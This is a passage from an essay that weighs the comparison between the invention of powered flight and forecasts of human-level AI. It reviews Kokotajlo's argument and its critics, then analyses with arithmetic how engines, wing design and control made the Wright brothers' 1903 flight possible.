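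Expressing the milestone as a single total is also a problem, because a developer can use 10²⁴ FLOP, as many have since done, without training anything the size of a brain. GPT-3's training took almost a third of that total, yet GPT-3 has less than a five-hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. It used so much computing because it trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 10²⁴ FLOP would put a brain-sized network of 100 trillion parameters through about 1.7 billion tokens. That is roughly one token every 19 milliseconds for a year, or one or two a second for 32 years. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague and did not commit to any one way of calculating the milestone.

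How much the milestone matters depends on what he calls special sauce, the design ingredients a system needs beyond size and training time. Shorty thinks developers can work these out within a few years. At the opposite extreme, someone might think AI needs as much special sauce as evolution put into the brain. Longs is in between, and expects developers to need a large search, brilliant new ideas or a close imitation of the brain. Cotra's 2020 model gives an idea of how far apart these views are. Its estimate for repeating evolution's computation was around 10⁴¹ FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than 10²⁴.

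The defensive claim barely helps to settle where in this range the truth lies. In the example with even odds, a forecaster who accepts it ends up at 51 percent instead of 66, about where they started. They need some other reason to move towards "near". For Kokotajlo, part of that reason is the precedent of flight, of which he writes, "I do think it is evidence, but it is weak evidence." He wanted someone to study other cases in which people tried to build a thing that nature had already made, since the precedent would be strong if flight turned out to be typical. Readers soon suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample, because it powers the stars but engineers have struggled with it for decades.

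### Kokotajlo's later reviews

In a self-review on the LessWrong copy of *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo wrote that he still endorsed the essay and still marvelled at how well his guess about engines had turned out. He kept seeing people cite the brain's efficiency and mysteriousness as a reason for longer AI timelines, and it frustrated him that he usually could not tell from a passing remark whether they meant the bad argument or a better one. Three years after the essay, he added that plenty of people were still making "the same old bogus arguments". A commenter linked to it again in December 2025, in a discussion of Open Philanthropy's past beliefs about AI.

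His main regret was a mistake in physics. To show that abundant power makes insight less necessary, the essay had asked readers to imagine an engine a hundred times better than the Wrights'. Almost any crude design would then fly, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity would not do this. A hanging lamp swings back because its hook stays in place, but when a rotorcraft tilts, its rotors tilt too, so their thrust still passes through the centre of gravity and nothing turns the craft back. Engineers call this mistake the pendulum rocket fallacy.

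Kokotajlo conceded that his example contradicted the point he wanted to make. He still thought the point was sound, but the embarrassment made him take "somewhat more seriously" the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

That response seems about right, and it affects his two claims differently. The defensive claim concerns what evolution would produce, so a mistake about rotors does not affect it. The predictive claim depends on the remaining problems becoming easy once there is enough of the key variable. In his own example, a craft with a hundred times the power still had no way to stay upright, and control was one of the problems the nineteenth-century Longs had warned about.

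## Critics who say flight is the wrong comparison

Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch, and thought this did not matter. Zador, Escola and 25 other neuroscientists and AI researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, later used the same example to argue the opposite in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022). They were responding to a saying they often hear in AI, that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They object that aviation's pioneers did study birds, and that some engineers still do. Nor is anyone in aeronautics trying to achieve "bird-level" flight, they add, whereas a major goal of AI is human-level intelligence. An aeroplane beats a bird at speed, range and load, much as a computer beats a person at calculating prime numbers. But engineers who wanted a machine to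 fly through dense forest and settle gently on a branch would benefit from studying how birds do it.

The point about the pioneers is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI researchers should ignore the brain. It is consistent with Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the flight argument, in which ideas borrowed from biology are among the things that could speed developers up.

The objection about aims is harder to answer. People who say that aircraft have surpassed birds are judging by speed, range and load, and leaving out everything that birds still do better. Those measures suited airlines and armies because they wanted to move people and goods. A developer who promises human-level AI has much less freedom to choose the measures, because human abilities already determine the list of tasks. The objection therefore applies fully to forecasts of human-level AI, but less to forecasts of transformative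 AI, which people define by its effects on the world.

Zador and colleagues propose an embodied Turing test, which a model of an animal, either in a robot or in a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. They believe that matching animals is most of the work of reaching human-level intelligence, because abstract thought is a recent addition to a much older ability to perceive and move. Since 2022, progress has mostly come in the opposite order, with language models becoming skilled at programming while robots remain clumsy. This is evidence against the idea that animal skills have to come first, but machines may still need them eventually.

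### Bird jobs

Alexey Guzey's *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* (2022), written partly by GPT-3, parodies lists of things that machines cannot yet do. Its narrator, who has been on a plane and found it loud and smelly, says that birds are the only "general flight" machines we know of. The narrator points out that no aircraft has ever thrown a goat off a cliff, as an eagle can, or pushed its competitors' eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick does. The narrator concludes that most bird jobs, such as carrying messages and hunting, are safe for the foreseeable future, and cannot see how aircraft could change war, business or travel. The webcomic Dresden Codak made a similar joke in *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010), in which a learned bird doubts that anyone could rebuild the delicate feathers of a wing, or recognise a "true bird" if they did.

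Guzey's satire argues that a machine can change the world without doing everything its natural counterpart does, but it does not show that the abilities AI still lacks are unnecessary. Some may be as irrelevant as throwing goats off cliffs is to an airline, while others may be as necessary as steering. The narrator complains that planes cannot navigate by themselves, and for most of the twentieth century human pilots supplied the judgement that planes lacked. AI can be very useful in the same way, with people filling the gaps. Anyone who forecasts that AI will soon do without those people needs separate evidence that the gaps are unimportant or about to close.

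Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes the comparison seriously but cautiously in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), which he wrote after hearing an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton wants machines that learn from experience as animals do. Karpathy doubts that this is practical, because animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, so evolution must have set up much of its brain in advance. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train a network on internet documents instead, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". The result seems to him less like an animal than a ghost, a statistical distillation of what people have written. Further training might make these ghosts more like animals, or they might remain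 permanently different and still change the world, in which case ghosts could be to animals as planes are to birds.

Karpathy said he held some of these views with "double digit percent uncertainty". That same month, in remarks that Willison (2025) quotes, he estimated that it would take about a decade to fix AI agents' shortcomings, including their inability to remember what people tell them.

Planes and language models also differ in what they take from nature. Developers make a language model largely by fitting it to human writing, whereas nobody built an aircraft by fitting a machine to millions of recordings of birds in flight. The success of language models is good evidence that developers need not copy the brain's mechanisms, but weaker evidence that they can do without brains altogether, because human brains produced the training text.

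### The catapult

Dileep George, then at the AI company Vicarious, worried that researchers might succeed at the wrong task. In *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2017), George describes a flight researcher who takes no inspiration from birds, writes down an objective for flight, and ends up with a catapult. If the objective were distance travelled through the air, a catapult would do well and a bigger one would do better, but building bigger catapults would never produce an aeroplane. Watching a bird would have shown the researcher what the objective left out, such as staying up and choosing where to land.

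George thinks catapults are extremely useful and sometimes better than flying, but he does not want anyone to confuse the two. He also finds it ironic that people cite the aeroplane's fixed wings as a reason to ignore biology, because by his account the idea that flight does not require flapping came from watching eagles soar on rising warm air.

George's example from AI is a DeepMind network that played the video game Breakout at what its developers called human level. His team found that small changes, such as adjusting the brightness of the picture, made the network play much worse but did not affect people at all. He wanted researchers to reserve the term "human-level" for tests that require a system to learn from few examples, handle data unlike its training data, and deal with new questions or tasks.

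These requirements make the objection testable, but they also limit it. If a system meets them, George can hardly still call it a catapult just because it works differently from a brain. None of the three is about neurons, and a researcher could write them all down after watching people learn, without studying neuroscience. So the catapult comparison seems to me a better argument for studying human behaviour than for studying brains.

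George regards the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and he expects people to build it one day.

### The Moon

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led a research group at MIT and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, accepts flight as an analogy for today's AI. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written in about 2020, he compares the field's early decades to balloons, tethered kites and gliders, and the effect of deep learning on AI to the effect of a good power-to-weight ratio on flight. He expects deep learning to transform the world, as aircraft did, and to improve until today's version looks quaint. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Better aircraft will never get there, because wings and propellers need air. The trip takes rockets, which work on different principles.

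Brooks also uses gravity to explain why nobody can say how long this will take. Among planets of equal density, surface gravity grows in proportion to diameter. He thinks that today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit from a planet twice as wide as Earth, and that on one four times as wide they might never be enough. The standard rocket equation shows how steeply the difficulty rises:

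starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(required change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Brooks thinks we are as ignorant about what human-level intelligence requires as people two hundred years ago were about what reaching orbit requires. Nobody then knew enough to calculate how a rocket's mass depends on the size of the planet. Reaching orbit from Earth requires a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second, and a very good chemical rocket expels its exhaust at about 4.4, so its starting mass must be about 8 times its final mass. On a planet twice as wide, the required change in speed roughly doubles and the mass ratio rises to about 70. On a planet four times as wide, the ratio is about 5,000.

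If we are that ignorant, however, the task could also be easier than Brooks expects. He admits that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works". The analogy explains his view clearly, but it gives no independent reason to think human-level intelligence is as far away as the Moon rather than across an ocean. A reader commented below the essay that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while a lot of interesting ground lies between present AI and a human mind. The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once believed that only a vital force could make the molecules of living things, but chemists then made more and more of them.

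Alan Blackwell makes a related complaint in his book *Moral Codes*, quoted in *He had me at "egg"* (2023). He reports that some people compare faith in ever more computing power to the belief that an aeroplane will eventually lay an egg if it flies fast enough. Blackwell is addressing the claim that machines will come to think subjectively, with emotions and consciousness. The comparison is less effective against forecasts that machines will do useful work, since aeroplanes are useful without laying eggs.

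Unlike most critics, Brooks publishes dated predictions and scores them. He made them on 1 January 2018 and reviews them every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks judged that they had held up pretty well and had been, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He updated them that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), which leaves these among the open ones:

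| Prediction | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 to 2040 |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
| An affordable robot can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2035 |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot has a real idea of its own existence, or understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

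In the same update, he marked two more predictions as correct 18 months early. He had said that before 2028 robots would not physically help elderly people with several daily tasks or carry parcels from a van into a house, and he saw no real progress towards either.

Brooks's record on robots is respectable, but a "no earlier than" prediction also counts as correct if the thing never happens, so these predictions test only whether other people were too optimistic. The record provides less evidence about the central claim of the Moon analogy, that present methods cannot reach human-level intelligence. The most relevant prediction was that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks counts large language models as fulfilling it, though he says he had no idea they would be the next big thing. But he also describes them as built on top of deep networks,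 with many more layers, which in his own analogy makes them a bigger aircraft rather than a rocket.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is impossible. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that can run on a computer. The second edition (2025) keeps this core argument.

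"Complex" has a special meaning here. An airliner is complicated, but equations describe its behaviour well. A complex system, such as the weather, keeps exchanging energy with its surroundings, and its parts and their interactions change over time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put most weight on one further property, non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate the failure of this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances:

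average across players: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 per round

growth for one player over time: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 per round

If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, because a few players become extremely rich. A typical player has about 52 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith then apply this to machine learning. A low average error in training predicts future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, meaning the same range of cases in the same proportions. Because human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, they conclude that no training set can be an adequate sample of it.

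A network with no guarantee of success in new situations may still succeed often, as people do, so this argument does not show that success is impossible. Non-ergodicity alone does not rule out an accurate model either, since a few lines of code can simulate the gamble exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, but the argument then depends on whether machines can handle novelty, which must be tested. They predict that machines will fail tests with constantly renewed problems. They distrust existing benchmarks because answers leak into training data, though they concede that a faulty test does not prove that the ability is absent.

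These critics have a better answer to the objection that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They agree that the brain is physical, but argue that a simulation needs the right equations and starting conditions, which nobody could obtain for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles of a brain. That is a strong argument against copying a brain particle by particle. They extend it to every other design by claiming that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, citing the effects of disease and intoxication. This assumes that if damage to a part of the brain impairs intelligence, then intelligence requires that part, an inference Steven Byrnes rejected in the case of glial cells.

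According to *Show Notes for Episode 3*, a podcast host suggested to Landgrebe that, since aeroplanes outperform birds without flying like them, an approximation of the mind might equal or surpass the original. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already opposed the idea that intelligence need not resemble ours. They argued that definitions which ignore human intelligence are too broad. If intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, then a one-millimetre worm that reproduces in a compost heap is intelligent.

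Landgrebe and Smith's own standard was open-ended conversation, which they considered necessary for any practical use of general AI and mathematically impossible for a machine. Chatbots now converse on almost any subject. An anonymous reviewer of Landgrebe and Smith's book in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) cited language models as the best evidence against their argument. Landgrebe and Smith respond that such models reproduce regular patterns from their training text without understanding anything. They may be right, and in 2019 they did require a machine to understand the texts it processes. But they also proposed to gauge intelligence by how well a machine mimics human dialogue, and language models have improved a great deal by that measure.

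Landgrebe and Smith mention aeroplanes in passing, remarking that no mathematical model covers the friction that slows an aircraft's tyres. Engineers build reliable tyres anyway, by testing them. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that tyres on a runway face a narrow range of conditions, while intelligence means dealing with conditions nobody tested for. Still, the example shows that engineers can sometimes build what they cannot fully model.

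In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) gives a more general reply, which distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same type. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Uploading a person's mind might require accuracy about that particular mind. General AI requires only a new member of the type "system with human-level intelligence", which need not be as complex as a human being. Simon also doubts that people cope with storms and stock markets as well as the argument assumes. People use rough and often faulty models, and if those are good enough for them, they may be good enough for a machine.

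Landgrebe and Smith reject the idea that the brain is a computer that copes by running models. They add that a program does not become a complex system just because its output resembles that of one. A supporter of the flight argument can accept this last point, since an aeroplane flies without being a bird.

Another reply, from Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), is that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that current mathematics is inadequate, and that an imperfect model might be enough. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever demanded perfection, and say mathematics cannot capture even a foraging parrot solving a new problem, at any level of exactness. Smith did leave a little room for future mathematics. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), he said overcoming the barriers would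 take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, and that he and Landgrebe were "not holding our breath".

Critics of the comparison with flight argue that intelligence has neither simple physics nor a clear measure of success. More engine power made flight easier because a few general principles connect power, speed and lift. If Brooks or Landgrebe and Smith are right, more computing power need not make intelligence easier to achieve. Anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground and stayed up, but if George is right, an AI system can do well on its developers' tests without being intelligent, much as a catapult can throw an object into the air without achieving flight.

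## What made powered flight possible in 1903

On 17 December 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, made four short flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in an aeroplane with a petrol engine they had built themselves. A few people dispute that they were first, but their aircraft, the Flyer, is the most relevant to Daniel Kokotajlo's use of the precedent. He thinks a single key variable, the power-to-weight ratio of engines, determined the decade in which people flew, and that insight determined only who did it. Engineers who have studied the Wrights tend to say that the engine was an easier problem than control. Some arithmetic helps show how far both views can be right.

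### The power needed to stay up

In steady level flight, lift (the upward force on the wings) equals the aircraft's weight, and thrust (the push of the propellers) equals drag, the resistance of the air. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, points out that inventors of the time already understood this much. An aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio is the number of pounds of lift it gets for each pound of drag, so a 700-pound aircraft with a ratio of 7 has to overcome 100 pounds of drag. Power is force times speed, and a propeller turns only part of the engine's power into useful thrust. Therefore:

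engine power = (weight × speed) ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

Kochersberger gives the Flyer's loaded weight as 750 pounds in *Reflections on the Wright Experience*. Orville's telegram to his father, which opens *The Achievement of Flight*, reported an average speed through the air of 31 miles per hour. The Wrights developed the Flyer from their 1902 glider, which had a lift-to-drag ratio of 7, according to Kochersberger. A museum text on Google Arts & Culture gives the propellers' efficiency as 66 percent, which was Wilbur's estimate. Engineers who later tested reproductions in a wind tunnel measured a little over 75 percent at the Flyer's speed.

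One horsepower can lift 375 pounds at one mile per hour, so raising the 750-pound Flyer straight up at 31 miles per hour would take 750 × 31 ÷ 375, or 62 horsepower. Level flight at that speed, with a lift-to-drag ratio of 7, takes one-seventh as much, or 8.9 horsepower. The engine must therefore supply 11.8 horsepower if the propellers are 75 percent efficient, or 13.4 if they are 66 percent efficient.

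The engine delivered about 12 horsepower. Hobbs reports in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* that Orville calculated a figure of 12.05 in 1904 by turning the old propellers with an engine whose output he had measured. Hobbs thinks the true figure in the air was probably slightly higher. The close agreement is partly luck, since the ratio of 7 belongs to a glider that had no engine or propellers in the airflow. But the Flyer stayed a few feet above the sand, where the ground improves a wing's lift. According to the University of Houston, the Wrights expected 67 pounds of thrust from each propeller at 30 miles per hour. If the Flyer needed all of that, the engine had to supply about 14 horsepower. On any of these figures, the Wrights had very little power to spare.

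The formula also shows how far good design can make up for a weak engine. The table below compares the Flyer with hypothetical versions of worse design. The lift-to-drag ratio of 5 is Kochersberger's figure for the Wrights' gliders before 1902, and the propeller efficiency of 50 percent is an invented value for a mediocre propeller.

| Lift-to-drag ratio | Propeller efficiency | Engine power needed |
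|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75% | 11.8 hp |
| 5 | 75% | 16.5 hp |
| 7 | 50% | 17.7 hp |
| 5 | 50% | 24.8 hp |

Robert Ash, who managed tests of reproduction Wright aircraft, says in Old Dominion University's *ODU Researchers Help Flight Centennial Celebration Soar* (2003) that the flight would have been impossible without the Wrights' propellers. The table supports him for the engine they used that day. But engines were improving quickly. Hobbs lists 15 to 21 horsepower for the Wrights' engine of 1904 and 1905, and 28 to 42 for the model they introduced in 1908, which weighed no more than their first. So the Wrights' better wings and propellers were equivalent to perhaps five years of progress in engines. That fits Kokotajlo's claim that growth in a key variable reduces the need for insight, at least for wings and propellers.

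### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo's own evidence is a graph in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, where engines reach the level marked for bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, searched for steam and petrol engines, mainly from before 1910.

Kokotajlo admits several gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines they had heard about. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so they understate the engine's power per kilogram. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up about half the weight. The figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. He says that doubling or halving it would leave the picture basically the same. That is probably true, but the uncertainty may be larger. Physiologists have measured values from about 100 watts per kilogram in birds flying steadily to nearly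 400 in quail bursting into the air.

Matching bird muscle in power per kilogram is a reasonable rule of thumb for an aircraft engine, but only if the aircraft's other proportions are similar to a bird's. The power an engine must deliver per kilogram depends on the aircraft's speed, its lift-to-drag ratio, its propellers and how much of its weight is engine. The Flyer's engine, with water and oil, weighed about 180 pounds, or 24 percent of the total, and on the figures above it had to deliver about 108 watts per kilogram. A bird's flight muscles are often around a fifth of its weight, and many birds fly at about the Flyer's speed, so it makes sense that the Flyer needed an engine roughly as good as muscle. With worse wings, it would have needed an engine that produced more power per kilogram.

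### Langley's better engine

Kokotajlo's reading would be most convincing if the inventor with the best engine had flown first. That inventor was Samuel Langley, an astronomer and Secretary of the Smithsonian Institution. According to a museum text on Google Arts & Culture, his assistant Charles Manly rebuilt an unreliable car-derived engine to weigh 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the best power-to-weight ratio in the world until 1906. *Selected Early Engines* (McCutcheon, 2022) lists the engine at 52.4 horsepower and 207 pounds, a weight that presumably includes water and accessories.

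| Engine, 1903 | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Wright, as flown (12 hp, 180 lb with water and oil) | 15 | 110 |
| Wright, most favourable figures (16 hp, 140 lb) | 8.8 | 188 |
| Manly, with McCutcheon's weight | 4.0 | 416 |
| Manly, museum figure | 2.4 | 685 |

Manly's engine therefore produced about four to six times as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine did in flight, and more than a quail's muscles do. Including the rest of the aircraft hardly changes the comparison with the Wrights. Langley's Great Aerodrome weighed about 850 pounds, so it had nearly four times as much power per pound of total weight as the Flyer.

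Langley had reason to be confident. Smithsonian magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* describes how his unpiloted Aerodrome No. 5, a 25-pound aircraft with a small steam engine, flew about 3,300 feet over the Potomac in 90 seconds on 6 May 1896 and landed gently on the water. The US Department of War gave him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a person. He launched it from a houseboat on 7 October 1903, with Manly aboard, and it collapsed and fell into the river. It did the same on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

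Peter Jakab, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told the magazine that Langley had just scaled up the model. This fails because, as Galileo recognized, weight grows faster than area. If every dimension is four times as large, the wings have 16 times the area but the machine weighs 64 times as much, so a frame that is strong enough in the model is too weak at full size. Jakab adds that Langley also misunderstood power, because his data seemed to show that an aircraft needs less power the faster it goes. That is true over a range of low speeds, where a slower wing must meet the air at a steeper angle, which creates more drag. Above that range, the power needed rises sharply. The controls were also poor, since the tail moved only up and down and the rudder was too near the middle of the aircraft to have much effect.

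The Aerodrome's failures show that a superb engine was not enough. They show the importance of control less clearly, because the aircraft broke up before anyone could find out whether Manly could steer it. Langley blamed the launching mechanism. Paul Dees, a Boeing engineer, argues more generally that earlier inventors failed because they tried to fly with power before they had dealt with the subtleties of control.

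### What the Wrights took from birds

An aircraft can tip to one side (roll), raise or lower its nose (pitch), or swing its nose left or right (yaw). Most inventors before the Wrights wanted a machine that would stay level by itself, and thought of steering it much like a boat. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer and the first person to fly gliders regularly, controlled them by swinging his body, and died in 1896 after that method failed.

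Wilbur got the idea of controlling roll by twisting the wings from watching birds, Culick writes. If one wing meets the air at a steeper angle than the other, it produces more lift, and the aircraft rolls away from it. The Wrights needed a structure that could twist without losing its strength, and they found one in the Pratt truss, a bridge design that the engineer Octave Chanute had used in a biplane glider. They braced their own wings this way, pulled the corners with wires, and tried the idea on a five-foot kite in August 1899.

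Twisting the wings was the main thing the Wrights took directly from birds, but they also drew on birds indirectly, through Lilienthal's work. *The Story of Airplane Wings* (Greydanus, 2020) recounts that Lilienthal had spent about twenty years studying the wings of birds, especially storks, building replicas and measuring their lift. A bird's wing is curved from front to back, and Lilienthal published tables of the lift such shapes produce. The Wrights used his figures to design their gliders of 1900 and 1901.

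Both gliders produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. Wilbur had expected the 1900 glider to carry a man in a 25-mile-an-hour wind with its wings tilted at about three degrees, but it needed nearly twenty. So in the autumn of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested over 200 wing shapes. They recorded how lift and drag changed with the wing's tilt, curvature, thickness and aspect ratio (its length relative to its width). They also concluded that a constant engineers had used in the lift formula for more than a century was too high, by about 60 percent according to Greydanus.

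The Wrights used these measurements to design their 1902 glider, which had longer, narrower wings and an improved lift-to-drag ratio of 7. They made about 250 flights in it in five days, the longest 622 feet. They used the same data to design a propeller, which has no counterpart in birds. No theory of propeller design existed, so they treated each blade as a twisted wing travelling in a spiral and looked up its lift in their own tables.

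The Wrights left out flapping and feathers. A bird's wings hold it up, push it forward and do much of the steering. George Cayley, an English inventor, had argued a century earlier that a machine should produce lift and thrust by separate means, and the Wrights followed him. The wing with more lift also has more drag, so when Wilbur twisted the wings of the 1901 glider to turn one way, the drag swung its nose the other way. To correct this, the Wrights gave the 1902 glider a vertical tail, which birds lack, and soon made it movable and linked it to the wing controls.

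Within about a decade, hinged flaps called ailerons had replaced wing twisting on most aircraft. Ailerons do the same job with rigid wings, so designers kept the bird's principle of giving the two wings unequal lift but not its method.

### Whether engines decided the decade

There is good evidence that the engine does not deserve most of the credit. Wilbur told an audience of engineers in September 1901 that people already knew how to build engines light enough for flight. He mentioned existing motors that he believed weighed 9 pounds per horsepower, half the weight he thought would suffice. The engine that flew in 1903 was heavier for its power than those motors. According to NASA, the brothers wanted 8 to 10 horsepower from an engine weighing less than 200 pounds, and built their own only because they could not buy one. Hobbs thinks manufacturers had little reason to take an order for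 one or two. The brothers had spent more than three years on gliders, but he estimates that they and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, had an engine running in about two months.

The Wrights found the engine easy to build because other people had spent decades developing engines. By 1902 the Daimler company in Germany had a car engine of roughly 40 horsepower, and Dayton had good foundries that could cast an aluminium engine block. Cayley, who sketched an aeroplane with a curved wing, a tail and a rudder in 1799, had none of this, and could not have powered his aeroplane even with complete wind-tunnel data. The time the Wrights spent on each problem therefore shows what was left to solve in 1899, not what had held flight back during the previous century.

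Unpowered flight offers another test of Kokotajlo's claim. A glider is powered by gravity and loses height as it flies. At a lift-to-drag ratio of 7, it drops one foot for every seven it travels in still air. Lilienthal was gliding in the early 1890s, years before a suitable petrol engine existed. Hobbs notes that the Wrights regarded gravity as their cheapest and most reliable source of power, and using it let them work on control without waiting for an engine.

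People eventually managed level flight on muscle alone. In August 1977 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the Gossamer Condor, designed by Paul MacCready, around a figure-of-eight course in California. The aircraft had a wingspan of 96 feet but weighed only 70 pounds, and flew at about 11 miles per hour. With Allen aboard, its weight times its speed was about 6 horsepower, a tenth of the Flyer's 62. Allen could sustain about a third of a horsepower, so the lift-to-drag ratio multiplied by the propeller efficiency must have been about 18, compared with about 5 for the Flyer. Allen weighed more than twenty times as much per horsepower as the Wrights' motor.

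So design can make up for a very weak engine, and matching the power of bird muscle is not strictly necessary. But forecasting depends on the date, and nobody took off and flew a useful distance under human power alone until 1961, when students at Southampton University did it with much better materials and nearly sixty years of aeronautical engineering behind them. If engines had stopped improving in 1850, powered flight would probably have come half a century later than it did. This is the best evidence I know of for the second half of Kokotajlo's distinction, that progress in engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived.

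The claim that insight decided only who would fly needs a separate argument, because a lack of insight might have delayed everyone for decades after the engines were ready. Culick is confident that someone else would have invented the aeroplane if the Wrights had not. He mentions John Montgomery, a Californian who experimented with wing twisting in the 1890s, unknown to the Wrights. Greydanus notes that designs for ailerons also existed by 1900. An idea that several people reach independently usually does not depend on any one of them.

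Early flights in Europe suggest that without the Wrights somebody would have flown within a few years and flown well within perhaps ten. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in 1906, and Henry Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in January 1908, skidding round the turns with his rudder. Both had much more powerful engines than the Wrights but less control. European pilots learned to bank properly only after Wilbur demonstrated it in France later in 1908. The evidence is imperfect, because Chanute had described the Wrights' gliders to French enthusiasts in 1903, and one of them, Ferdinand Ferber, was in touch with the brothers.

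I think Kokotajlo's distinction holds, but in a weaker form than his. Engines explain why nobody flew in 1850 and why several people were close to flying around 1905. His graph alone can't show this, because aerodynamic knowledge was improving in the same decades. Lilienthal published his tables in 1889 and Chanute his survey of the field in 1894, and a graph of the best available wing data would also have reached an impressive level just before 1903. We can't tell from one success which of the two trends made it possible. The stronger evidence comes from the failures before there were engines and from the half-century it took to fly without one.

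The Wrights solved the problem of control quickly because they could practise on gliders, each attempt was cheap, and a glide of a few hundred feet was enough to show whether a change had helped. More power would not have solved it, just as more power would not have kept Kokotajlo's imaginary rotorcraft upright.

### Theory that came after the aeroplane

The Wrights had measurements, and they understood the balance of forces. They did not have a theory that explained why a wing produces the lift it does. That theory was just beginning. Wilhelm Kutta, a German mathematician, published his first paper on it in 1902, drawing partly on Lilienthal's observation that air should flow smoothly off a good wing's rear edge. In 1906 the Russian scientist Nikolai Joukowski published the general result:

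lift per metre of wing = air density × airspeed × circulation

Circulation measures how strongly air flows around the wing, which in practice means how much faster it moves over the top than underneath. Kutta's condition about the rear edge determines its value for a given wing shape and angle. Drag took longer to explain. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl explained how a thin layer of air next to a surface creates friction and can break away. At the end of the First World War he published a theory of wings of finite length, which explains why the long, narrow wings of 1902 worked better. Greydanus dates the use of mathematical theory in wing design to the 1920s and 1930s.

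The lack of theory caused the Wrights problems mainly with stability. Like all their contemporaries, they never wrote down the equations for an aircraft's rotation. The Flyer was unstable in pitch, so a small disturbance grew unless the pilot corrected it. Kochersberger's data from a flight of the 2003 replica show the pilot moving the front control surface about twice a second. In 1904 the brothers tried to reduce these oscillations by moving the engine, and with it the centre of gravity, backwards. A single flight showed that this was the wrong direction. They eventually carried as much as 70 pounds of ballast at the front.

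When a gust lifts an aeroplane's nose, the wings produce extra lift, which acts at a point called the neutral point. This extra lift pushes the nose back down if the centre of gravity is ahead of the neutral point, and raises it further if the centre of gravity is behind. George Bryan and W. E. Williams published the first correct analysis of an aeroplane's stability in 1904, but aircraft builders did not know of it. Culick says that nobody had the neutral-point argument until the English engineer Sidney Gates put it forward more than thirty years later.

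Even after that, engineers sometimes found designs by experiment before theory could supply them. In 1965, Richard Whitcomb of NASA was looking for a wing that would work near the speed of sound. Many of his colleagues were looking to theory for one, but he reshaped a wing with putty in a wind tunnel and found the form that airliners now use.

It took longer still to explain birds. One remaining puzzle was how they fly steadily without a vertical tail. Most aeroplanes without one fall into an oscillation called Dutch roll, in which they rock from side to side while the nose swings left and right. The few that manage without one, such as the B-2 bomber, mostly use drag flaps on the wings. Birds have no such flaps, yet they glide steadily even through turbulent air. Biologists suspected that birds do this by reflex, constantly making small changes to the shape of their wings and tail, but no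 aircraft had ever flown that way.

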